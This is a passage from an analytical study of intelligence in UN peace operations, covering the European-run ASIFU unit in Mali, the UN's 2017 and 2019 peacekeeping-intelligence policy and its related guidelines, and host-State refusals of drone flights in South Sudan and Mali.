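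ASIFU could order only its own two companies to collect information. The battalions answered to the sector commanders. A Dutch special forces unit, which visited remote communities and gave out phone numbers, answered to the force commander, as did the Dutch helicopters. ASIFU got information from these units only if its officers knew the right people. It trained the battalions to improve their reporting, with mixed results. A Bangladeshi river unit asked for standard forms and sent better reports afterwards. The battalion from Niger, which according to one ASIFU member did not report at all, did not start after the training.

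Incoming reports then went to a cell in Bamako, which translated them where necessary, checked them and entered them into a central database. Van Dalen writes that ASIFU's companies sent all their data to this cell, but Rietjens and Dorn found that the Swedes sent only finished reports and kept back the reports from individual sensors. UN officials treated this as a national restriction, and ASIFU's Dutch commander could not overrule it. Rietjens and Dorn's account is more convincing, because van Dalen was writing only a few months after the Swedes arrived and was describing how the system was designed to work.

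Analysts compared the reports and wrote assessments. The main product was the Quarterly Outlook, which set out scenarios for the next three months, named the places where violence was most likely, and considered how the peace talks in Algiers might end. The Swedes also used support staff as analysts. Their legal adviser surveyed the rule of law around Timbuktu, and their pastor wrote about tribal groups.

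ASIFU sent its reports mainly to the force commander. It sometimes also sent them to the civilian head of mission, which annoyed the JMAC, whose job was to report to the head of mission. The reports rarely reached the battalions that patrolled the roads.

### The closed network and the two Mauritanian officers

ASIFU stored its information on TITAAN, a secure Dutch military network built to NATO rules. TITAAN needed special terminals, which few field bases had, and could not exchange data with SAGE, the UN's incident database. Staff did not use both because they would have had to enter everything twice. Only people from NATO countries with the right clearance could read what was on TITAAN. Before sharing a document with anyone else in the mission, ASIFU's staff had to declassify it or remove the sensitive parts.

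The rules limited access to the database even for some of the unit's own members. Sweden was ASIFU's second-largest contributor, but ASIFU could not share the database with it directly because it did not join NATO until 2024. Rietjens and Dorn connect this restriction to the Swedes' refusal to hand over their sensor reports, as intelligence officers tend to share information with people who do the same for them.

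In 2014 Ladsous persuaded the president of Mauritania, Mali's western neighbour, to send two intelligence officers to the mission. They were likely to know the region far better than a Dutch or Danish analyst on a six-month tour. Ladsous realised only later that they could not work in ASIFU, because it held information and equipment that only NATO countries could access. He described the episode at a public discussion in July 2016.

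The Mauritanians would have needed access to TITAAN to read earlier reports, compare them with what they knew and add their own. Without it, they could have briefed their European colleagues, but they could not have checked their views against the database or corrected its mistakes. The UN could not give them access because the network and its rules belonged to others. The UN's peacekeeping chief and a head of state had agreed on the posting, but they could not place the two officers in the unit, even though it was formally under UN command.

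The barrier was less strict for Europeans. Finland, then outside NATO, was a founding member of ASIFU, and Switzerland and Austria, which are still outside NATO, later sent staff. *Intelligence in United Nations Peace Operations* (2017), a Norwegian study based on interviews in Mali and South Sudan, describes the staff as coming from NATO members and associated states. By July 2016, twelve countries were taking part, all of them European.

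### Forecasts for a force under attack

The force commander and the sector commanders most wanted to know who might attack a convoy that week. ASIFU's job was to look months ahead, while the U2 and the intelligence cells in the battalions were responsible for current threats. Most of Rietjens and Dorn's interviewees thought those cells could not do this job because they lacked analysts and even computers. With no proper archives, each new rotation started almost from scratch. Commanders therefore pressed ASIFU to fill the gap, and its staff felt that this took time away from their longer-term work.

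Van Dalen accepts that the pressure was understandable when peacekeepers were being killed, but argues that a mission which only reacts to incidents will be unprepared for the next one. He has a point, but a forecast is useful only to a commander with troops to spare, and MINUSMA had almost none. Most of its soldiers guarded their own bases and convoys, and hardly any could operate at night. In October 2014 ASIFU advised the mission to close some bases to free troops for other work, but the mission did not do so. Rietjens and Dorn also cite the lack of troops as a main reason why the force headquarters made little use of ASIFU's long-term reports. The alert-response gap recurred because the mission had better analysis but no additional soldiers to act on it.

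Sensors could not guarantee a warning either. The French company Thales had put up a tethered balloon with a high-resolution camera over the UN camp in Kidal, mainly to warn of attacks. On 12 February 2016 fighters attacked the camp at daybreak with mortars, rockets and a ground assault. They killed six Guinean peacekeepers and wounded 30 others. Shrapnel damaged the balloon, which stayed in the air, and Thales could not repair it for many months. A former member of the mission's civilian staff said such pictures were hard to interpret because an approaching vehicle might carry a bomb or belong to a contractor. The Norwegian study found that belief in technical sensors was exaggerated, even though one of its two authors had helped to set up ASIFU.

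### Offices that kept information to themselves

TITAAN was only part of the reason information did not circulate. The JMAC, ASIFU and the UN's security department each wanted to be the first to give the mission's leaders important news. ASIFU and the U2 each believed it was in charge of military intelligence. ASIFU had more people and better training, and a full colonel led it, while the U2's chief was only a lieutenant colonel. But under the mission's rules, the U2 directed the whole military intelligence process on the force commander's behalf. In mid-2015, the intelligence staff of the eastern sector did not know the intelligence officers of their own battalions.

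Many African contingents treated intelligence as a matter for commanders. A patrol leader who saw something told his chief, who told the battalion commander, who telephoned the sector. A U2 officer complained that the force commander could then contradict the morning briefing with news that the U2 had never received. Telephoning is quick and may well be better than a database entry for an urgent threat, but nobody can look up the information six months later.

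The French counter-terrorism force in the region, Operation Barkhane, shared little with anyone. It trusted the Dutch special forces more than it trusted ASIFU's company on the same base, and it often gave the special forces information on condition that they did not pass it on. The mission also had reason to keep some distance, because it could have lost its reputation for impartiality by cooperating closely with Barkhane.

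### The case for the unit

Van Dalen considers ASIFU a success worth repeating elsewhere. According to him, the company in Gao gave early warning as security worsened there and exchanged information with 47 local organisations and other partners. In Timbuktu, Swedish soldiers formed a line north of the city when rebels tried to take it, and they stopped the Malian army from firing artillery indiscriminately towards the north. In both cases, soldiers in the right place protected civilians, but van Dalen does not explain how much ASIFU's reports contributed. He also writes that most of the scenarios in the Quarterly Outlooks came true. He gives no count, and readers cannot judge the claim without knowing how many scenarios each Outlook contained and how precise they were.

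Others in the mission also praised the unit. Lollesgaard told the Security Council in June 2015 that ASIFU was a good example of modern intelligence methods in peacekeeping. A UN police officer told the researchers that the police had no decent database and were glad they could ask ASIFU for names. Dutch and Swedish interviewees credited the Swedish laboratory with identifying several suspects and helping to disarm explosives, which probably saved lives. Rietjens and Dorn add that the mission's human rights and civilian protection staff admired the reports written for them, though their source is van Dalen.

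Rietjens and Dorn call ASIFU a "mixed success". They believe it showed that deep analysis is possible in a peace operation, and they blame its problems on how the UN and the contributors fitted it into the mission. Van Dalen's account mostly agrees with theirs on what went wrong. He lists UN staff with no training in intelligence, turf disputes, too few troops to act on warnings and short tours of duty among his own unit's problems. He attributes most of these to introducing a new idea into an old organisation and expects them to fade. Rietjens and Dorn place more weight on the closed network, which better explanations could not have opened.

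### Whether a few States may run a mission's intelligence

Van Dalen acknowledges that some countries objected to a unit made up only of north-west Europeans. He defends the unit by arguing that intelligence depends on confidence, which the seven founders had gained from earlier deployments together. He adds that they could share the cost and that common procedures let them start faster. But he concedes in a footnote that such exclusivity "is untenable in the long term" within the UN.

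The argument for secrecy is stronger than he suggests. Abilova and Novosseloff point out that the UN classifies documents but, unlike most countries and NATO, has no procedure for prosecuting people who leak them. Staff often shared sensitive material through personal contacts. A trader in Gao who described an armed group to a Dutch officer had good reason to want that information kept on a network few people could access.

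Critics replied that the excluded countries were taking most of the risk. By October 2016, 91 of the 109 MINUSMA personnel killed came from countries in the region around Mali and six from Europe, according to *African peacekeepers pull the weight in Mali*, a brief from the Danish research institute DIIS. One member of the mission's staff told Abilova and Novosseloff that troop contributors saw ASIFU as "only taking care of white people in MINUSMA". The Europeans answered that only their systems were secret and that they were willing to share their reports. They were sincere, but African battalions seldom received the reports and could not ask about information whose existence was hidden from them.

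Excluding African soldiers also made the intelligence worse. They had the languages and local knowledge that the Europeans lacked, but *Inequality hampers intelligence gathering in Mali*, another DIIS brief, reported that mistrust and poor cooperation between the two groups left those skills unused. In their reply, the Europeans assumed that information moves from the analysts to the troops, but the analysts needed much of their information from the troops.

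The arrangement also limited the UN's control over its own mission. The UN had owned the drone images in Congo, but the Mali mission's richest database was on a Dutch network, and whether the force commander could make full use of it might depend on his nationality. Abilova and Novosseloff concluded that a unit like ASIFU needed a "NATO-compatible" force commander to work. The UN had already faced this problem in the 1990s with the officers loaned to its New York intelligence unit. Protecting sources justifies limiting a system to vetted users, but not choosing those users by alliance. The UN could have protected sources with its own secure network and clearance rules open to officers of any member State.

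Malians had the least say in ASIFU's work. Its reports covered subjects including their government, their tribal relations and their leaders' whereabouts, but Malians had no access to them. Mali's government later restricted the mission's surveillance.

### What the UN changed and what it kept

The mission first tried to get its offices to coordinate. Procedures drawn up in December 2014 led to a Joint Coordination Board. The JMAC, ASIFU, the U2, the police, the security department and others met on it weekly, chaired at first by the JMAC's chief and later by a deputy head of mission. The board set up working groups that wrote joint reports on subjects such as terrorist attacks in Bamako. It could not give orders, but after a year all the intelligence offices told Abilova and Novosseloff that it was useful.

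UN headquarters then reviewed the experiment and concluded that ASIFU was not the best model for MINUSMA or for peace operations in general, largely because its civilian specialists duplicated staff the mission already had. In 2016 the UN set about bringing ASIFU and the U2 together. The force headquarters moved from a hotel in central Bamako, at least half an hour from ASIFU's camp near the airport, to a new base at the airport. ASIFU was to come under the U2, which settled who was in charge. The civilian offices, including the JMAC, stayed in the city centre and were now farther from the force headquarters.

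Van Dalen had foreseen such a merger. He had wanted ASIFU to direct its own companies at first, because he feared that sector commanders would scatter the sensors in pursuit of the latest incident. Once the commanders had enough experience, they would take over the companies and ASIFU's headquarters would join the U2. In mid-2015 he thought the mission was not yet ready. Officers were still working under the ASIFU name when Duursma interviewed them in January 2017.

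According to *UN Peacekeeping Intelligence*, a 2017 article on the experiment, some political and military leaders still hoped to use such units in other missions, while others warned that the units could deepen the divide between soldiers and aid workers. The lasting results were more modest. A Mali Mission Secure Network, run under a UN contract, replaced TITAAN and removed the technical reason for tying access to NATO. The idea of a coordinating board also survived in the UN's general policy of 2017. The revised version, the UN Department of Peace Operations' *Peacekeeping-Intelligence* (2019), includes an annex listing the core members of a coordination mechanism for missions.

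## The UN policy on peacekeeping-intelligence

ASIFU had been working in Mali for about three years before the UN adopted a general policy on how its missions should handle intelligence. The peacekeeping department issued the first version on 2 May 2017. A revised version replaced it on 1 May 2019, and the department was still issuing new guidelines under it in 2025. These documents settle some of the questions that arose in Congo and Mali, including who owns the data and who may pass it to an army, but they give much less guidance on what a host State may refuse.

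### From a definition to a list of principles

*Finding the UN Way on Peacekeeping-Intelligence* (Martin-Brûlé 2020), a study for the International Peace Institute, a New York think tank, traces how the policy's text changed. The 2017 policy defined peacekeeping-intelligence as a mission's "non-clandestine acquisition and processing of information" in a directed cycle, to meet the needs of decision-makers and support the safe and effective implementation of the Security Council's mandate. European governments had pushed for the policy after their experience in Afghanistan, while many members of the Non-Aligned Movement feared the "NATO-ization" of peacekeeping. Some governments also held that only clandestine methods can produce intelligence, which would make the UN's definition self-contradictory.

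The department avoided the argument by leaving the term undefined. The 2019 policy instead sets out purposes and seven principles. Officials also put a hyphen between "peacekeeping" and "intelligence" to distinguish the activity from the work of national services, and some governments then dropped their objections.

The revision also narrowed the purposes for which a mission may collect information. The 2017 definition covered anything that helped a mission carry out its mandate, which may include supporting elections or reforming an army. Some States had worried that this wording would let missions gather intelligence on the host government. The 2019 text, from the UN Department of Peace Operations, lists situational awareness, the safety of UN personnel and the protection of civilians. The policy also sets three aims: a current picture of operations shared across the mission, early warning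 of imminent threats, and an understanding of risks and opportunities as the wider situation shifts. The last aim is still broad. A mission could no longer easily defend an ASIFU-style study of corruption unless the study bore on one of the listed purposes, for example by showing that unpaid soldiers were robbing villagers at checkpoints.

The policy is an internal instruction signed by the head of the department, not a treaty or a Council resolution. Its principles are mandatory for everyone in a peacekeeping operation who handles peacekeeping-intelligence, and staff answer for compliance through their chains of command. It gives host governments and local residents no right to bring a claim. The policy cannot bind troop-contributing countries directly, so it calls for agreements that hold their units to a standard at least as high as the UN's when they handle sensor data. It also requires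 contracts with companies to make all the data the exclusive property of the UN.

The policy applies only to material that a mission manages within its intelligence cycle. Routine reporting stays under other UN rules, even when the content is sensitive. If a civil affairs officer and an intelligence officer write down the same conversation, different safeguards may therefore apply to the two notes.

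### What the seven principles require

All collection must comply with the mission's mandate, the UN Charter and human rights law, including the rights to privacy, free expression, assembly and association. Staff must take particular care not to expose sources "or potential sources" to harm. Potential sources are also at risk because armed men in a village may punish someone who could have spoken to the UN but never did.

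A separate principle confines the work to the purposes of awareness, safety and protection, and another bans clandestine activity.

The policy has a single sentence on sovereignty, which requires missions to respect that of all States, including the host State and its neighbours. The mention of neighbours meets Rwanda's 2013 complaint in principle, but the sentence does not specify how far across a border a drone's camera may look, or settle the old dispute over whether a host government may veto a flight.

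The principle of independence requires a mission's intelligence work to be "fully autonomous" from any national intelligence system and to keep an exclusively international character. ASIFU's closed database would be very hard to reconcile with that. The policy does allow missions, under certain conditions, to receive intelligence from governments and to share their own with them.

The principle of accountability requires people who make decisions about intelligence to be competent to make them and to answer to the head of mission and ultimately to the Secretary-General.

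The last principle, security and confidentiality, limits confidential products to staff who need them for their official duties. Sharing inside the mission is the default, and staff should mark a document confidential only in exceptional cases, for instance when disclosure could endanger someone. Missions may run closed computer systems, but access should depend on a person's duties, not nationality.

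The policy also covers data retention, which was unsettled when MONUSCO began flying drones. Finished intelligence products count as permanent historical records, and each mission must send them to the UN Archives twice a year and when the mission closes. Sensor data follows separate retention schedules, which may require its destruction. Archiving the finished products preserves institutional memory and evidence, but a report that identifies a witness can endanger that person for as long as it remains accessible. Separate UN rules on personal data, adopted in 2024, are also relevant to such records.

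### When secrecy is forbidden

The policy defines clandestine activity as acquiring information or intelligence in a way meant to "assure secrecy or concealment of the activities" because they are "illicit" or "inconsistent with the legal framework, principles, policies and mandates" of UN peacekeeping operations.

The definition therefore depends on why the mission hides something. An officer may meet a frightened witness in private, and a patrol may watch a road from cover, because the aim is to protect people and the activity is lawful in itself. An officer who breaks into an office to copy files and hides the burglary because it is a crime has acted clandestinely. If the officer broke in and copied the files openly, the act would fall outside the definition but still break the rule that all collection must be lawful.

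The word "illicit" causes difficulty because the policy does not specify whose law applies. A government could pass a law forbidding anyone to photograph its soldiers. A mission that then quietly photographed them to document an attack on civilians would be breaking national law while carrying out its Council mandate. The mission's lawyers would cite the status-of-forces agreement and the mandate, and the government would cite its statute and the sovereignty principle.

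The department's guidance is inconsistent on this point. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *Open-Source Peacekeeping-Intelligence (OPKI)* (2022), which covers publicly available information, repeats the 2019 definition but then describes clandestine collection as collection designed to conceal the nature of the operation, without requiring that the operation be unlawful. Under that wording, the private meeting with the witness could count as clandestine. The 2019 policy ranks higher, so its narrower definition should prevail, but an officer who had read only the guidelines might reasonably refuse the meeting.

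### Who directs collection and who approves its use

The policy prescribes a cycle of direction, acquisition, examination and collation, analysis, and dissemination. It resembles the cycle ASIFU's officers used, but is under civilian authority. A head of mission might use it, for example, to find out whether the dry-season movement of cattle herders will lead to attacks on farming villages.

A Mission Peacekeeping-Intelligence Coordination Mechanism turns that concern into "information requirements", usually written as questions. Its chair is a civilian, preferably the mission's chief of staff. Its core members are the JMAC, the intelligence offices of the military and the police, and the UN's security department, and the JOC is a permanent member. The JMAC leads the drafting of a plan that matches the questions to the people and equipment that can collect the answers, and the mechanism approves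 the plan. The force and the police base their own plans on this one and assign their own patrols, drones and other assets. Urgent requests can go outside the plan, but decisions remain under the authority of the head of mission or their delegate.

This fixes a weakness seen in Mali, where ASIFU could task only its own two companies. It should also spare battalions from guessing what headquarters wants to know.

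A second document, the mission's support plan, must list acceptable and unacceptable methods for the equipment the mission has, along with the legal and privacy considerations that apply. Staff check the information from patrols and drones and store it in common databases, and analysts from different offices interpret it. The head of mission is ultimately responsible for who receives their analysis. The mission must keep a register of classified products sent and received, and a table of who may see which confidential material.

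The arrangement has two weaknesses. The mission's human rights and legal offices are not core members of the mechanism, although its chair may invite them to attend permanently or for particular subjects. The head of mission, the main user of the intelligence, is also accountable for ensuring that it is collected within the rules.

### Sharing with armies and other outsiders

The 2019 policy already allowed a mission to share intelligence with a host State's forces if sharing fell within its mandate and the head of mission approved. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *Sharing Peacekeeping-Intelligence* guidelines (2022) set out a procedure for this, which became mandatory on 1 December 2022. The procedure covers spoken exchanges as well as documents, so intelligence shared in informal conversation must also be recorded in the register.

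A mission must make two assessments before it shares anything outside the UN. The first covers the recipient, including its mandate and human rights record. Staff can reuse this assessment if they keep it current, and the guidelines suggest reviewing it at least every three months. The second covers the particular product and what the recipient is likely to do with it. For information of immediate use in the field, the office that originally obtained it must also support the sharing.

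When the recipient is an army or police force, the human rights assessment follows the UN's 2011 human rights due diligence policy, which covers UN support to non-UN security forces. Information counts as support, as fuel and transport do. The UN may not give support if it has substantial grounds to believe there is a real risk that the force will commit grave violations and the authorities fail to reduce that risk. Grave violations include war crimes, as well as summary killings, torture or rape on a significant scale. If a force that already receives support commits grave violations, the UN must press the authorities to end them and must suspend its support if they do not.

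A bad record does not automatically disqualify an army. The government can remove an abusive commander or keep a particular brigade out of an operation, and the mission can then reconsider. A flat ban would leave the UN with little influence over forces it works beside every day, though critics of an army may find this conditional approach too lenient.

The recipient must agree in writing not to pass the material on without the mission's written approval, a rule known as originator control. It must also agree to use the material only for the safety of UN personnel, situational awareness or the protection of civilians, never to use it to commit or facilitate abuses, and to protect classified material to an agreed standard. The mission must remove any detail that, combined with other information, could identify a source, a witness or a victim.

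### A request from the host army

In a hypothetical case, a mission learns that about 60 fighters have camped beside a school where 400 displaced people are sleeping. A brigade commander in the national army hears that the UN knows where the fighters are and calls the local UN commander to ask for the coordinates.

The UN commander should not give an answer over the telephone unless the head of mission has delegated that authority to him and the assessments are done. The mission first has to decide who would receive the information. If it names the whole army, any artillery unit in the country might be entitled to the coordinates, so it would be better to name only this brigade and forbid it to pass them on. The mission's human rights staff then examine the brigade's record. They might find, for example, that it shelled a village two months earlier and that nobody investigated.

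The second assessment depends on what the brigade can reasonably be expected to do, which is attack. An attack might protect other villages from the fighters, so the purpose condition does not necessarily rule one out. The commander could also say that he wants the location only for situational awareness, which the guidelines allow. The mission can write a narrower condition, for example that the army may use the information to block the group's exit but not to shell the camp.

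The coordinates could also expose whoever told the mission about the camp, if only one trader passed the school that day.

The mission should refuse to give the coordinates because a shelling two months ago has not been investigated and there are no new safeguards. It could ask for a commitment not to use artillery, the removal of the officer responsible for the earlier shelling and a UN observer at the brigade's headquarters, and reconsider if the government agreed. It could also send its own troops to the school. The guidelines allow partial sharing, so the mission could also warn the army that civilians are sheltering in the district without naming the school. That might save the civilians, but the army might also use the information to target the area.

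Refusing to share intelligence can also cause harm. An army that knows only which district a target is in may shell the whole district. The guidelines' sample questions for assessing a product cover the harm that sharing it might do but not the harm of withholding it, and a careful mission would add a question about that. The guidelines contain no emergency exemption, so in urgent cases staff must go through the same steps more quickly.

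Suppose instead that the army agrees to the conditions, receives the coordinates and shells the camp anyway. The mission must then stop sharing intelligence with the army while it investigates internally, and may resume only if the findings are positive and a fresh assessment supports it. Since the mission cannot take the coordinates back, its only penalty is to withhold future intelligence, and the government can respond by withholding flight clearances.

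### Paying for information and listening to phones

A separate rule forbids paying informants, which the ban on clandestine activity does not by itself rule out because payments can be lawful. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *Acquisition of Information from Human Sources for Peacekeeping-Intelligence (HPKI)* (2020) took effect that September. Martin-Brûlé, who studied the text before it was signed, describes bans on paying sources and on giving them tasks. Government officials could serve as sources only with the host State's written consent. The text also recommended that two UN staff attend each meeting.

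These limits make an informant more like a willing contact. A UN training course, *Lesson 3.8b HPKI*, accordingly defines a human source as a person willing to share information with the UN's trained staff. The limits protect the source, whom an armed group could more easily accuse of spying if the UN had paid her or sent her to look at a camp. They also remove a motive for sources to invent stories. But the Cruz report, a 2017 report on peacekeepers' deaths, said that missions lacked "networks of informants", and such networks are difficult to build when a mission may not ask people to find anything out.

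The rules on small favours were unclear at first. Payment was forbidden, but nobody had defined it, so offices with money to spend gave local contacts prepaid phone cards. In poorer offices, some analysts paid their own work phone bills to stay in touch with people. The offices that gave out phone cards obtained more information.

Phone interception is harder to judge, because the 2019 policy has no specific rule on it. A mission's right to run its own communications does not include listening to other people's. If national law forbids the interception and a mission conceals it for that reason, it is clandestine and the policy bans it. Government authorisation removes the sovereignty problem but makes the privacy problem worse, since the government may expect to hear the recordings. An armed group's unencrypted radio traffic is an easier case, because anyone nearby with a receiver can hear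 it.

A Security Council mandate could expressly authorise interception, and the mission's support plan would then have to state which methods were acceptable. The department has issued guidelines on human sources and public information, but its 2025 list of related guidance includes none on intercepted signals. Martin-Brûlé reports that UN police took part in clandestine practices typical of national intelligence in Kosovo, Haiti and Timor-Leste, where they acted as the police force or helped to build one. This was one reason the UN found it difficult to write a peacekeeping-intelligence handbook for its police.

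### Social media and donated images

The UN's open-source guidelines require staff to consider public information before using any other method, because it is cheap, quick and less dangerous. Staff may read public posts but may not use fake accounts, hide their employment when they interact with people online, or hack into a site. Here too, they may not pay or give gifts for information, although a mission may buy commercial products such as satellite images. They need approval from headquarters to use the dark web, a part of the internet built for anonymity, on UN equipment.

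A mission may let analysts use an organisational account, which shows that they work for the UN but keeps their names private. This is a sensible compromise between honesty and staff safety.

The rules are weaker on how analysts may use the posts they read. ASIFU's use of location data to find local leaders would count as open, since it required no false identity, but it could still violate the right to privacy, which the guidelines mention only in general terms. The guidelines also treat political rallies and religious sermons as public sources where nobody expects privacy. A congregation that notices a UN analyst taking notes may well disagree, and people may stop speaking freely. Operators who attend must not invent an identity, but the guidelines do not require them to say who they are.

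Accepting images from a national intelligence service can make it harder for a mission to remain independent. The mission must rate the reliability of the donor and the credibility of the material, and ask why the government offered it and whether it serves a political purpose. It must refuse any material if there is a real risk that the information came from torture or another grave violation. The donor decides whether the mission may share the material, so a government could show a mission evidence of a massacre and prevent it from giving that evidence to others.

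The receipt procedure does not include a check on whether the donor collected the images clandestinely. The ban covers only what the mission does, so it does not apply to a State's spy satellite or secret drone flight. A strict reader might call this a way around the ban. The practical defence is that a mission should not ignore a warning of a coming attack because of how another State obtained it.

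The more serious danger is that the donor chooses what to show. A government at odds with one armed group can send images of that group's camps but none of its ally's camps. For that reason, a mission may never base a decision solely on donated intelligence. Yet the same guidelines require the head of mission to act immediately on intelligence about an imminent threat. A mission can satisfy both rules by sending a drone or patrol to check, if one is available and the host State lets it move.

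### What happened when missions applied the policy

Martin-Brûlé visited the missions in the Central African Republic, Congo, Mali and South Sudan between 2016 and 2019, and interviewed officials until February 2020. Much of the evidence therefore describes the system's early years, under the 2017 policy or before it.

Every mission had set up a coordination mechanism, but staff said that senior leaders seldom told them clearly what they needed to know, so offices relied on their own ideas of what was needed. In one mission, military observers from different bases patrolled the same area, wrote the same report and left other areas uncovered. Weekly or fortnightly requests for information also made little allowance for travel time, since a team might need two or three days just to reach the place.

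Databases had also multiplied. Most missions had two official systems, and nearly every office kept its own files, often because staff did not trust the shared ones. In some missions, analysts waited five days to two weeks for data they had requested. One mission had logged a car crash and an accidental drowning as protection-of-civilians incidents. Such errors are easy to miss in a single report but can distort any count of attacks.

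Staffing also strained the principle of independence. By informal custom, an American, a French and a Portuguese staff member held posts in the Joint Mission Analysis Centre (JMAC) in the Central African Republic, and British and Norwegian staff held key posts in South Sudan's. Colleagues wondered what these officials told their embassies, so they put less in writing. It was harder for the department to change whom governments placed inside the UN than to replace a Dutch network with a UN one.

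Much of the expertise still came from the same governments. The UN's web page *UN Peacekeeping Intelligence* lists Denmark, Germany, Japan, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands as funders of its training academy, and all but Japan had helped found ASIFU. Unlike ASIFU, the academy teaches UN methods to staff from many countries. Working groups of member States also drafted the 2019 handbook for military intelligence staff. Some States wanted methods close to NATO's, and UN officials then added human rights considerations and placed the military's work under civilian leadership.

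Staff in Gao, Kidal, Ménaka and Mopti shared more information than their colleagues in Bamako, partly because they lived close together and faced the same shelling. In Mopti, a common discussion platform was enough to improve sharing.

### Bombs, captured phones and prosecutions

The newest guidance, the UN Department of Peace Operations' *Technical Peacekeeping-Intelligence (TPKI)* (2025), took effect on 1 March 2025 and covers physical evidence from homemade bombs, weapons caches, documents, phones, computers and captured drones. Specialists first examine a bomb site and send useful parts to a laboratory in the country. Difficult cases can go to one abroad. Analysts may be able to link several attacks to the same bomb maker by comparing parts from them. A captured drone's memory may show where it took off.

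The guidelines warn that this work can require many people and a lot of money while producing only a small amount of specialised information. They advise missions to start with a basic capability and expand it if the threat requires it.

They also provide that, where necessary and possible, technical intelligence "will be shared" for investigations and prosecutions, whereas earlier rules concentrated on whether a mission could share intelligence with a host State. The aim is to bring people who attack peacekeepers to trial, which missions have often struggled to do. Host State security forces remain subject to human rights due diligence. Because a prosecutor's office is usually civilian, the mission can adapt the assessment for it, and should ask what will happen to a suspect in custody.

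A fighter's phone may hold the numbers of relatives, traders and other people who never agreed to deal with the UN. Fingerprints from a bomb can identify its maker, or someone who innocently handled one of its parts. The guidelines require respect for human rights law but contain no separate safeguards for phone contents or biometric data, such as fingerprints and DNA.

Under the new guidelines, missions may not use technical intelligence to help target people or groups with force unless their mandate explicitly provides for it, and then only in a way that seeks to reduce harm to civilians. The 2019 policy has no equivalent rule, even though MONUSCO had used drone images to check targets since its early flights. Compliance with the new guidelines is only "strongly recommended", whereas the guidelines on open sources and on sharing are mandatory. However, the seven principles still bind everyone.

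### What outsiders can check

The 2019 policy was an internal document until the UN declassified it for public distribution in October 2022. Anyone can now compare a mission's known conduct with the rules and say with some confidence, for example, that using fake accounts or paid informants was a breach.

Judging whether a mission generally complies with the policy is much harder. The support plan that lists its permitted methods and the plan for collecting information may both be confidential. The UN's internal oversight office must have access to registers of shared intelligence, which let it trace who approved a transfer, who received it and what assessment supported it. Journalists, local human rights groups and the host State's parliament have no such access. Even the oversight office can trace only what staff recorded, and staff can most easily leave out the informal exchanges that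 most need checking.

Member States receive somewhat more information than the public. According to the United Nations, the peacekeeping department sent them reports in February and September 2025 on the progress of its wider reform programme. Such reports can show whether missions have created the required offices and trained their staff, but not whether a particular army used a set of coordinates lawfully. Neither the 2019 policy nor the sharing guidelines require a mission to tell people that it has passed on information about them, and neither gives those people a way to complain.

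## South Sudan and Mali: host States that refused surveillance

The 2019 policy left open whether a government may veto a flight. South Sudan refused to let the UN mission there have drones. Mali accepted them for years, until a new military government grounded them, accused UN investigators of spying with satellite images and told the mission to leave.

### South Sudan and the photographing of military sites

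South Sudan became independent in July 2011, and the UN set up a mission, UNMISS, to help build the new State. In December 2013 a power struggle between President Salva Kiir and his former deputy, Riek Machar, turned into civil war. Tens of thousands of people fled to UN bases, and the Security Council made protecting civilians the mission's first task. The national army was now one of the main threats to the people UNMISS was protecting.

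In 2015, after the trial in Congo, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asked for unarmed drones for the UN mission in South Sudan. According to *An UN-Manned Misconception* (Amonson, 2023), the government objected that it did not need them and that they might photograph its military sites. Officials also said that there were no terrorists in South Sudan to use drones against, although the UN had not asked for armed drones.

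The Council took Ban's side. In resolution 2241 of October 2015 it asked him to complete the mission's deployment, including drones, and it repeated the request that December in resolution 2252. Neither resolution ordered South Sudan to open its airspace to drones, although the Council was acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind States. The government kept refusing, and the Council did not penalize it for refusing.

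Amonson considers most opposition to UN drones a misunderstanding, since the aircraft are unarmed and collect the same kind of pictures as the UN's crewed planes and helicopters. That may reassure a government that fears air strikes, but it does little for one that is fighting a war and does not want an organisation with staff from almost every country to hold pictures of its barracks. South Sudan's army also had something to lose even if no picture leaked, because UNMISS human rights officers were documenting killings by government soldiers.

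Crewed flights were also restricted. In December 2012 the army shot down a UN helicopter, killing its four Russian crew, and in 2014 the mission lost another to gunfire. UNMISS has since sought "flight safety assurances" from the parties before it flies. Sharland, Pendlebury and Champion (2024) found in *The Role of Air Power in UN Peacekeeping*, a report for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, that these assurances gave both the ruling party and the opposition, in practice, the power to close parts of the country to peacekeepers. An official could block a flight by leaving the request unanswered.

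It is hard to say how much the mission lost by having no drones. In July 2016, during heavy fighting in Juba, the capital, soldiers attacked a hotel compound about a kilometre from a UN base, killing a journalist and raping aid workers. People inside phoned and texted for help, but no peacekeepers came. The mission already knew about the attack, so a drone would have given it no new information. Drones would probably have been more useful in the countryside, where rain closes the roads for months and an attack may be over long before a patrol hears of it.

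Amonson lists South Sudan among the places where peacekeepers recently used drones, but the list also includes Nigeria, which has no UN peacekeeping mission. A year later, Sharland and colleagues still counted South Sudan among the governments that refuse drones. Their evidence is better, and it indicates that UNMISS still had no surveillance drones in 2024.

### Flight bans in Mali

Mali's elected government had let MINUSMA fly drones, first for ASIFU, the European-run intelligence unit, and then for a larger German contingent in Gao. The Germans brought the Heron, a drone that can stay in the air for about a day. Drone flights were routine while the French force, Operation Barkhane, controlled the airspace.

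Army officers seized power in Mali in August 2020 and tightened their hold in a second coup nine months later. By early 2022 fighters from Wagner, a Russian private military company, were working alongside the Malian army, and France was preparing to leave. In January 2022, after West African States imposed sanctions on the junta, the Malian authorities grounded every MINUSMA aircraft. They soon lifted the ban but began requiring prior authorisation for flights, which they described as part of managing Malian airspace. Sharland and colleagues report that most of the flight requests Mali refused or ignored in late 2022 were for drones.

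One of the Malian government's open aims was to control the mission's human rights inquiries. When the Security Council renewed the mandate in June 2022, Mali's ambassador said his government could not guarantee the mission freedom of movement for these inquiries unless the government agreed beforehand. Drones could film operations by the army and its Russian partners in places investigators could not reach.

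In August 2022 Germany suspended most of its operations after Mali refused clearance for a flight carrying replacement troops. From October Mali also stopped clearing flights by Germany's Heron drones, and the German soldiers could no longer do much reconnaissance, which was their main job. In November Germany decided to bring its roughly 1,100 soldiers home by May 2024.

The ban was only one reason the Herons achieved less than they might have. According to Sharland and colleagues, the mission did not use them fully, and some regarded them as the wrong tool for supporting combat operations. A Heron can watch a large area for a long time, but it cannot intervene when a convoy is attacked.

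### What the refused flights cost

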